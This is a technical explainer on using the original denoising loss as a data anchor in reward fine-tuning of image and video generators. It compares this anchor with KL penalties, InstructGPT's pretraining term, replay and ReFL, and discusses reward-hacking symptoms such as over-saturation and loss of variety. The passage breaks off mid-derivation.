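# Adding the original denoising loss to reward fine-tuning of image and video generators

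## Diffusion models, reward fine-tuning and two ways to hold quality

Diffusion and flow-matching models are neural networks that generate images and video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They learn to do this from large collections of captioned images. Developers often then use reward fine-tuning, which trains the network further so that its images score higher with a reward model, a function that estimates how well people would like an image for a given prompt. The score rises, but the images often lose detail, realism or variety. Researchers have two main remedies. One penalises the fine-tuned model for moving away from the base model, the generator as it was before reward fine-tuning. The other keeps training the network on its original task, removing noise from real captioned images, while it learns to raise the reward.

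### Learning to remove noise

A widely used training recipe comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by Ho, Jain and Abbeel. It takes a clean training image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random value for every pixel and colour channel:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ is the noise level. As it rises from 1 to 1,000 in the original experiments, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and $x_t$ goes from a nearly clean image to almost pure noise. The formula computes $x_t$ directly for any noise level, which keeps the computation needed for training low.

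The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, receives the noisy image, the noise level and (in a text-to-image model) the caption $c$. It predicts the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

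Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training images, by dropping the weights that the bound attaches to each noise level. Dropping them made the images much better. On a standard set of small photographs, the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17, though the likelihood bound got slightly worse. Training with the denoising loss is therefore close to likelihood training but emphasizes heavily noised images more.

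Flow matching changes the path and the target. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flow-GRPO*, the noisy image now lies on a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. A point moving along that line has the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, noise minus image, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|(\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

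Most recent image and video generators use this form. Both losses are squared errors on a training image with known noise added, and both are called "denoising loss".

To generate an image, a sampler starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes a little of it. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, while later systems use 40 or 50. At any step, the sampler can instead subtract all the predicted noise to get a rough guess at the finished image. Some reward methods rely on this guess, which is blurry early on and good near the end.

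Text-to-image systems commonly use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)$. A larger weight $w$ pushes the image further towards the caption.

### Reward models

A network with a low denoising loss imitates its training images, including the dull and badly captioned ones. Reward models are instead trained to predict human preferences. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators' rankings of four to nine generated images per prompt, which gave 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. Its network $f$ scores an image for a given prompt and was trained with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(f(\text{better}) - f(\text{worse})\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores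 into a probability. On prompts held out from training, the image that people preferred received the higher score in 65.1% of pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP score, an older measure of the match between text and image. Two annotators agreed about as often (65.3%), so part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among people.

PickScore and Human Preference Score (HPS) are reward models of the same type. Other rewards are rule-based. For example, software can read the text in an image and compare it with the prompt, or an object detector can count objects such as giraffes.

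He, Ye and colleagues (2025) stress in *GARDO* that a learned reward is trustworthy only near the images it was trained on. The pairwise loss constrains scores for images like those that annotators compared. The network also scores images unlike any of these, but no human judgement supports those scores. Fine-tuning searches for high scores, so it readily reaches such images. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the term over-optimisation for this failure, in which the learned reward is inaccurate on unfamiliar samples and the generator produces images of low real worth.

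Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated some of the blind spots in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as warped objects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 133, and a popular aesthetic score in only 84. The set is small and was chosen to expose defects, so it shows that the blind spots exist but gives little evidence of how often they matter.

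### Following the reward

Most reward models are neural networks, so reward-gradient methods can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score. Backpropagation then carries this gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator. Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps took a lot of compute and was prone to exploding gradients. Using only the last few steps worked better, with a final HPS score of 0.350 for five steps and 0.303 for all 50. On an aesthetic score, the paper's most efficient variant learned more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. ReFL, an earlier reward-gradient method, applies the reward to a one-step prediction of the finished image, and it also kept the denoising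 loss in training.

Policy-gradient methods need only the score, so they also work with rules that have no gradient. They treat each denoising step as a random choice with a known probability. The current model generates samples, called rollouts, and the update follows an identity that Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*:

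$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model generates $x$, and $b$ is a baseline. Training makes a sample more likely if its advantage, $r(x)-b$, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Flow-GRPO generates several images for each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each image's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 20, 20, 22 and 22, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 20.9, 20.9, 21.1 and 21.1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A trivial difference in score therefore counts as much as a meaningful one. Flow-matching samplers are normally deterministic after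 the initial noise is drawn, so Liu and colleagues replaced theirs with a random version that has the same distribution at every noise level.

A newer family of methods computes the flow-matching loss on the rollouts themselves, weighting each one by its advantage, instead of using step-by-step probabilities. Passaro and colleagues describe this as up to about 50 times faster. These methods are easy to confuse with the remedy of continued training on real images because both use the same formula. Here, however, the images come from the model, and the reward determines whether the update moves the model towards them or away from them.

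### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but the images look worse to people. Liu and colleagues give a clear example, in which they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a rule-based reward for object counts, colours and positions, with no penalty on drift. Accuracy on that task rose from 63% to 95%, but DeQA, a learned measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on unrelated prompts, and the ImageReward score halved.

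The visible symptoms depend on the reward:

- **Colour.** HPS favours striking colour. Clark and colleagues found that it made images more colourful and less photorealistic, and Hong and colleagues saw over-saturated, unreal scenes after training on it. Their generator, Janus-Pro, does not work by denoising, so the fault lies with the reward more than with diffusion.
- **One repeated style.** When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty, the outputs converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Drift in style can also override the prompt: *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows a request for a storybook illustration that came back as cinematic photorealism.
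- **Missing backgrounds.** The same work used a reward against unrequested decoration, which also wiped out harmless background detail and left a flat white field. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) likewise treats white backgrounds as a sign of hacking.
- **Noise and texture.** A reward for correct lettering led to noisy images with blurred backgrounds in the tests of He and colleagues. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress and, with enough training, got harsh fine-grained texture and an octopus with more than eight arms.

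Loss of variety is the hardest of these to catch with automatic scores. Measures that rate one image at a time, such as DeQA, cannot detect it. In the PickScore experiment, DeQA rose slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16, while the images became near-copies of one another.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Clark and colleagues take hacking as evidence that the rewards are deficient and that better ones would fix it. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) offers a proof that collapse onto a few samples follows from maximising expected reward. The average reward is highest when all the probability sits on the top-scoring image, and the objective adds nothing for variety. Consistent with this view, Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward network's units during training, but the model still collapsed.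 A better reward model can stop rewarding noise textures or extra arms, but a reward that scores images one at a time won't protect variety unless a great many images tie for the top score.

### Two remedies

Both remedies add a second term to the objective. The KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ with a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the base model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

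KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the penalty is usually the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on the fine-tuned model's own samples, so it requires no training images.

The other remedy requires images and can do without a reference model. It adds the denoising loss on a fixed set of captioned images, with a weight $\lambda$:

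$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}$$

A denoising loss added to reward fine-tuning is a data anchor. ReFL used one alongside reward gradients, and a later method, DDRL, brought it into reinforcement learning. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL's anchor as a forward KL divergence rather than the standard reverse KL.

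Forward KL is an average over the data, and reverse KL an average over the model's own samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that minimising forward KL is the same as maximum-likelihood training, because forward KL depends on the model only through the average log-probability of the data. The denoising loss is linked to forward KL because it comes from a bound on that same average.

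For a small example, take a prompt for which 90% of images are photographs and 10% are drawings, both in the data and in the reference model. Fine-tuning then makes drawings rarer. With natural logarithms the two divergences are:

| Share of drawings after fine-tuning | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| none | infinite | 0.11 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the drawings vanish, because the data still contain them and the model gives them almost no probability. Reverse KL levels off at $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11. *CoDMD* (2026) derives the general rule that a model that reproduces one component of a mixture and drops the rest has a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that component's weight. The value is low here because drawings were rare to begin with, and a model that kept only the drawings would have a reverse KL of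 2.3. The table contradicts *TMPO* (2026), which describes collapse to a single mode, or cluster of similar images, as free of penalty under reverse KL.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match, so the choice between them matters only when something keeps the distributions from matching. The cause can be a model too simple for its target. In *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025), a single bell curve fitted to two peaks spreads over both under forward KL and covers only one under reverse KL. In reward fine-tuning, the cause is the reward itself, which pulls the distributions apart.

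## Origins in language-model training and early image work

Image researchers took the idea of a data anchor from language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text collected mostly from the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned it on answers written by people, trained a reward model on human rankings of answers, and then used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to raise the reward. People liked the new answers much better, but the model became worse at skills that the reward did not measure, such as answering questions about a passage or translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an "alignment tax".

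### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes the original training task into reinforcement learning. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the current model $\pi_\phi$'s answer, and $r$ is the reward. The $\beta$ term is the KL penalty, which uses the model before PPO as its reference. The $\gamma$ term is the log-likelihood of text $z$ drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$. These coefficients multiply quantities on different scales, so one cannot tell from their sizes which term dominates. Training used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time.

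The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows when each prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

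The PPO column already includes the KL penalty, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of the pretraining term. Without worked examples, scores recovered less consistently. DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO, and the pretraining term raised it only to 15.2. Human preference for the answers hardly changed.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, a stronger KL penalty, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. With the pretraining term, any $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the lost scores, and some of these values reduced the reward only slightly. Penalising distance from the original GPT-3 gave similar results to penalising distance from the fine-tuned starting model,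 so the choice of reference model does not explain the difference.

A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, where the reward is supposed to change the model. A heavy penalty there blocks the intended change and protects other behaviour only indirectly, while the pretraining term acts directly on other kinds of text.

The KL penalty was still needed after the pretraining term was added. Human ratings were poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Training on old data can bring back a model's old faults as well as its skills, and the pretraining term made answers less truthful in some cases. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of the largest model's answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69% with one prompt format and from 59% to 32% with another, but rose from 38% to 49% with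 a third.

### Replay, KL penalties and weight averaging

Language researchers call mixing in old data "replay". When Ouyang and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty, they changed both the formula and the text on which they computed it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) separates the two for ordinary fine-tuning by computing either the usual next-token loss or a forward KL divergence on the same replayed text. The KL divergence led to the least forgetting, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more. So a KL term can work well when it is computed on the right text, and much of InstructGPT's result may come from the data rather than the type of loss. The comparison uses single training runs with a heavy replay weight of 10.

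The replayed text doesn't have to come from the original training set, which developers of open models seldom publish. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) used an open collection of web pages instead and still found replay very effective at limiting forgetting in Qwen models. It recommends combining replay with a KL penalty. *Forgetting in Language Models* replaced real text with the model's own samples, which also worked.

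Reports disagree on how much pretraining data to mix in. Ouyang and colleagues found that with four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) also recommends using much more pretraining data than PPO data, and warns that too large a coefficient on the pretraining term impedes alignment, while one that is too small has little effect. Yet the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes using only about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. Qwen and InternLM2 also kept a KL penalty, as did the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). Qwen's developers found that the KL penalty alone was enough for common sense and reading comprehension, but not for code and mathematics. The reading comprehension result contradicts InstructGPT's, and the Qwen report ties the finding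 to its particular reward model.

Weight averaging, which takes a weighted mean of the network's weights before and after RLHF, is an alternative to replay that needs little compute. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the two on OpenLLaMA-3B, a model whose pretraining data are public. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation. Even the largest replay set covered only about 0.03% of the pretraining text, so some skills may hardly have appeared in it. In a separate test, averaging also beat KL penalties of 0.05 to 0.2, but neither test compared replay with a KL penalty.

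How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that models forget much less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, mainly because they train on their own samples and to a lesser extent because of KL regularisation. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model predicts forgetting across both methods. These findings are compatible because training on its own samples can keep a model close to the base model even without an explicit penalty.

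*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes replay in a simplified model with one cluster of old outputs and one of new outputs. Under forward KL, training on new data alone drives the share of old outputs to zero. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data is old, old outputs make up exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of the best solution. Under reverse KL, replay does not change the best solution and only ensures that old outputs keep appearing in small batches. PPO-ptx does change the best solution, because it adds a separate likelihood term to the objective.

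### Supervised and reinforcement losses in one stage

Recent work on reasoning models also adds a likelihood loss to reinforcement learning, but usually on worked solutions to the same kind of problem. This is meant to reach a high reward sooner, and protecting unrelated skills is at most a side effect. *SRFT* (2025) sums the two losses and finds this more efficient than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. But in *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), a plain sum with a fixed weight of 1 did worst of all the methods tested on school mathematics problems, well below reinforcement learning alone. The paper concludes that some supervised updates work against the reward, and argues for selecting the useful ones during training.

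Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, take their supervised examples from the model's own past successes. They show that the changing stream of training data can itself cause forgetting. They saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order led to more forgetting in all six settings. For a Llama model on programming tasks, average accuracy per problem ended 12.4 points below its earlier best with ordered data and 4.3 points below with shuffled data. Adding a likelihood loss on stored successes to live reinforcement learning reduced forgetting, and final accuracy was similar or higher. The stored answers include only those the reward already counts as correct, so they offer little protection to qualities the reward ignores, which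 are the qualities a data anchor has to protect in images.

### Reward-weighted images with a pretraining loss

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, cite InstructGPT as the model for their pretraining loss. They wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to get colours, counts and backgrounds right, as in "two green dogs on the table". People marked about 27,000 generated images as good or bad matches to their prompts, and a reward model $r$ learned to predict the marks. The generator then minimised

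$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big]$$

The first term trains the network to imitate images $x$ that the original model generated for prompts $c$, giving more weight to images with higher rewards and none to those with a reward of zero. The set of generated images stays fixed, so this is weighted supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning on newly generated images. The second term, the data anchor, uses 625,000 captioned images filtered for predicted attractiveness from LAION, a public web collection. Each batch contains 256 generated images and 256 from LAION.

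Lee and colleagues removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed. A lower FID is better, and the reward is an average over 120 test prompts:

| Model | FID | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus the data anchor | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The last two rows show the effect of the anchor alone. Fine-tuning without it raised FID by 7.05, and adding it removed 4.26 of that increase, about 60%, without lowering the reward. This evidence is narrow because FID compares outputs with real photographs, which favors an anchor that trains on real pictures. Human raters compared the finished model with the original, but not with the version that lacked the anchor.

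By a two-thirds vote, those raters still judged the original model's images to be of higher quality more often than the fine-tuned model's, in 15% of cases against 10%. Some prompts produced over-saturated or unrealistic pictures, duplicated objects or less variety. Lee and colleagues attribute these problems partly to the narrow human data and the small pretraining subset. They also tried a method that needs no fine-tuning, in which the original model generates 16 images and the reward model picks the best four. Compared with these selected images, the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better in 20% of cases and worse in 10%, but were of higher quality in only 3% and lower quality in 20%. The anchor reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not raise quality to that of selected images from the original model.

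### Prior preservation without a reward model

*DreamBooth* (2022) had already used a similar loss term for a different purpose. The method teaches a generator one subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that serves as the dog's name. After plain fine-tuning on so few pictures, the model starts to draw every dog as that dog and repeats the poses in the photographs.

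To prevent this, the frozen base model first generates about 1,000 images for the prompt "a dog". Training then adds the denoising loss on these images to the loss on the photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\big\|\hat{x}_\theta(x_t,c)-x\big\|^2+\lambda\,w_{t'}\big\|\hat{x}_\theta(x'_{t'},c')-x'\big\|^2\Big]$$

The photograph $x$ has the caption $c$, and the generated image $x'$ has the general caption $c'$. The network $\hat{x}_\theta$ predicts the clean image instead of the noise, $w$ weights the noise levels, and $\lambda$ is 1.

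In a test on 15 subjects, adding the term reduced the similarity between ordinary members of the class and the trained subject from 0.664 to 0.493, so other dogs, for example, looked less like the trained dog. Diversity rose from 0.371 to 0.391. Likeness to the subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684, a small change given that *DreamBooth* treats differences of around 0.1 on this scale as significant to users. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) is more critical, finding that the term often reduces likeness to the subject and that a smaller weight restores some of it.

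Because the preserved images come from the base model, they hold the network to what it could already do, flaws included. Real photographs can also pull it towards something better. Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, show what the choice means for reward-weighted training. If the anchor images come from the same base model as the rewarded ones, the two terms of Lee's loss merge into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[-(r(x,c)+\lambda)\log p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big]$$

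The anchor then only adds a constant to every reward. Two images with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have weights in the ratio 9 to 1 without the anchor and 1.9 to 1.1 with $\lambda=1$. An anchor on real photographs is not equivalent to adding a constant, because it brings in images that the base model did not make.

### Where the analogy with language models breaks down

InstructGPT and Lee's method both combine a reward term with the original training loss on data like the original data. They differ in how exactly each can compute these terms. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and the log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. InstructGPT can therefore compute exactly the likelihood of any text and the log-ratio of that likelihood to the reference model's. A diffusion model can reach the same image by countless denoising paths, and Fan and colleagues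 point out that the total probability over all of them has no closed form. Training can therefore only approximate the $\log p_\theta$ in Lee's formula, using a denoising loss derived from a bound. A KL penalty on finished images has the same problem, so *DPOK* replaces it with an upper bound that sums the divergences at every denoising step.

InstructGPT's two loss terms also act on largely different inputs, because its pretraining text is mostly unlike the customer prompts used for the reward, but in image generation both terms train the model to turn a caption into a picture. The denoising loss can then work directly against the reward on similar prompts, and the quality of the images used for that loss matters more.

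InstructGPT, Qwen and InternLM2 combined a pretraining loss with a KL penalty, while image methods often use only one of the two. Lee and colleagues used only the pretraining loss and suggested that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty might do better. *DPOK* tried this without the pretraining loss and generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both prompt matching and image quality. Its supervised baselines used no real images, so the result does not compare a KL penalty with Lee's pretraining loss. For video, *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a denoising loss on real clips, assuming that real clips have perfect motion. InstructGPT's ratings were poor without a KL penalty even when pretraining data were included, which is a reason to test such a replacement before relying on it.

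## ReFL and ImageReFL: the loss alongside reward gradients

Lee and colleagues trained their generator to imitate a fixed set of scored images. ReFL, short for Reward Feedback Learning, instead trains the generator using the reward model's gradient, and it also keeps the original denoising loss. Xu and colleagues published ReFL in 2023 together with their reward model, ImageReward. They use the denoising loss to prevent rapid overfitting to the reward and to stabilise fine-tuning.

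### One round of ReFL

ReFL fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a latent, a compressed version of the image. A separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Each round of training updates the network's weights twice, once for each loss:

1. The algorithm takes a captioned image from the pretraining data, computes the denoising loss on it and updates the weights.
2. It takes a prompt from a separate list, draws a latent of pure noise, and picks at random one of the last ten of 40 sampling steps.
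3. It runs the sampler up to that step without storing the intermediate results that backpropagation would need.
4. It runs the network at the chosen step and stores those results this time.
5. It removes all the noise that the network predicts at that step, which gives a one-step guess at the clean latent, and decodes the guess into an image.
6. The reward model scores the image for the prompt.
7. The algorithm converts the score into a loss, sends the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the single step from item 4, and updates the weights again.

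The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D,\;\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Y}\big[\phi\big(r(p,\,g_\theta(p))\big)\big]$$

The first is the ordinary denoising loss, where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of a training image $x$ with caption $c$. In the second, $p$ is a prompt from the list $Y$, $g_\theta(p)$ is the image that items 2 to 5 produce, and $r$ is its reward. The function $\phi$ turns the reward into a loss, and $\lambda_r$ sets the reward's weight. In the general formula for a data anchor, the weight $\lambda$ multiplies the denoising loss instead.

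Xu and colleagues set $\phi$ to ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Taken literally, this would train the generator to push positive scores down to zero. The trainer in their ReFL Python package instead uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-r)$. An image with a reward of 0.5 has a loss of 1.5 before weighting, and any image with a reward above 2 has a loss of zero and no further effect on the weights. ImageReward scores have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the cap is about two standard deviations above the mean. The cap guards against reward hacking independently of the anchor, because it removes the incentive to push a single image's score to an extreme.

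The steps that receive gradients are at the end of sampling, but the paper numbers them in two ways that appear to conflict. The main text gives steps 30 to 40, counting up from pure noise. The settings give steps 1 to 10, counting down to the finished image, as samplers usually do. The steps numbered 10 to 1 in the settings are the 31st to the 40th that the sampler runs.

Xu and colleagues chose this range after scoring one-step guesses throughout the sampling process. Before step 15, every guess scored low, regardless of how good the finished image was. Between steps 15 and 30, some of the good images began to score higher than the rest. After step 30, the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. The algorithm picks a step at random because training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results.

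### Settings and human ratings

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the denoising loss, they selected 625,000 images from LAION-5B by predicted aesthetic score, much as Lee and colleagues had done. The prompts for the reward came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. Each round used 64 images and 64 prompts, with a reward weight $\lambda_r$ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

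The two losses were therefore computed on different kinds of text. Web captions describe existing pictures, while user prompts often contain requests such as "8k" or "highly detailed". A denoising loss on web captions constrains the model's response to such prompts only indirectly, so reward training can change that response more freely, but the response is also less protected.

To compare ReFL with other methods, Xu and colleagues gave each method datasets of 20,000 samples and trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. At 64 images per round, ReFL would have finished in a little over 300 rounds. People then ranked the resulting images for 466 user prompts and 90 prompts from a benchmark of difficult requests. The win rates below are against the base model, so 50% means no improvement:

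| Method | Denoising loss on real images | User prompts | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | yes | 58.79% | 58.49% |
| Dataset filtering | yes | 55.17% | 51.72% |
| RAFT, one round | no | 49.86% | 42.31% |
| Reward-weighted training | yes | 39.52% | 43.33% |
| RAFT, two rounds | no | 30.85% | 33.02% |
| RAFT, three rounds | no | 20.97% | 26.19% |

Reward-weighted training is Lee's method from the previous section. Dataset filtering trains on real images and on high-scoring and low-scoring generated images, and adds "Weird image" to the start of the low-scoring images' prompts. RAFT generates 100,000 images, fine-tunes on the 10,000 best and repeats the process with the new model.

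RAFT, the only method in the table without real images, got worse with every round, which fits the idea that training on real images preserves quality. But reward-weighted training also uses real images, and it still did worse than the base model, and also worse than one round of RAFT on user prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its reward weights, which lie between 0 and 1, so the model still imitates poor images to some degree. Because the methods also differ in how they use the reward, the table isn't enough to tell how much of ReFL's performance comes from using real images.

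A second evaluation in the appendix gives a similar win rate of 58.38% on user prompts, which Xu and colleagues advertise as 58.4% with the code. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 0.61, about half a standard deviation. Generating 64 images with the unmodified base model and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score raised the average to 1.34 and won 73.33% of comparisons, but took 64 times as much compute per image. ReFL training with HPS as the reward instead raised the average ImageReward score to 0.47. This is some evidence of real improvement, because a model that only exploited flaws in HPS would be less likely to score well on a different reward model.

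The gain is modest, and the training run was short. Reward hacking usually gets worse as training continues, so these experiments are a weak test of the denoising loss. Xu and colleagues also report neither FID nor any measure of variety for their fine-tuned models, so the evaluation leaves out what the loss is meant to preserve. People ranking images may notice a loss of detail, but they are unlikely to notice that a model now draws the same face for many prompts.

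### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues varied the reward model's backbone and the size of its training set, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes a ReFL run without the denoising loss or with a different weight on it. They say the loss prevents rapid overfitting, which may reflect what they saw during development, but they give no figures for it.

The released trainer, dated May 2023, leaves out the denoising loss, running items 2 to 7 of the algorithm but not item 1. It reads captions from the dataset but never uses the images. The program adapts a standard script for training with the denoising loss and still accepts a few of that script's options, such as an offset to the added noise, but the training loop doesn't use them. Anyone who runs the package as supplied therefore gets reward-only training under the name ReFL.

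Later work that compares against "ReFL" may be using either version. If a researcher uses the released trainer and finds that images lose variety, the result applies to reward gradients without a data anchor, not to the algorithm in the paper.

### Alternating two updates or summing two losses

The published algorithm updates the weights for one loss and then for the other, whereas the general formula for a data anchor adds the losses and makes one update. With plain gradient descent, the two procedures are almost the same. Let $D$ be the denoising loss, $R$ the weighted reward loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Two updates in a row give

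$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\nabla D(\theta)-\eta\nabla R\big(\theta-\eta\nabla D(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla(D+R)(\theta)+\eta^2\,\nabla^2R(\theta)\,\nabla D(\theta)$$

The last term is the difference between making the two updates in sequence and making a single update on the sum of the two losses. It arises because the first update has already moved the weights slightly when the algorithm computes the reward gradient. It contains the square of the learning rate, so it is normally negligible at the learning rate ReFL uses.

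Most image generators train with Adam, however, and Adam rescales gradients. For every weight in the network, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}$$

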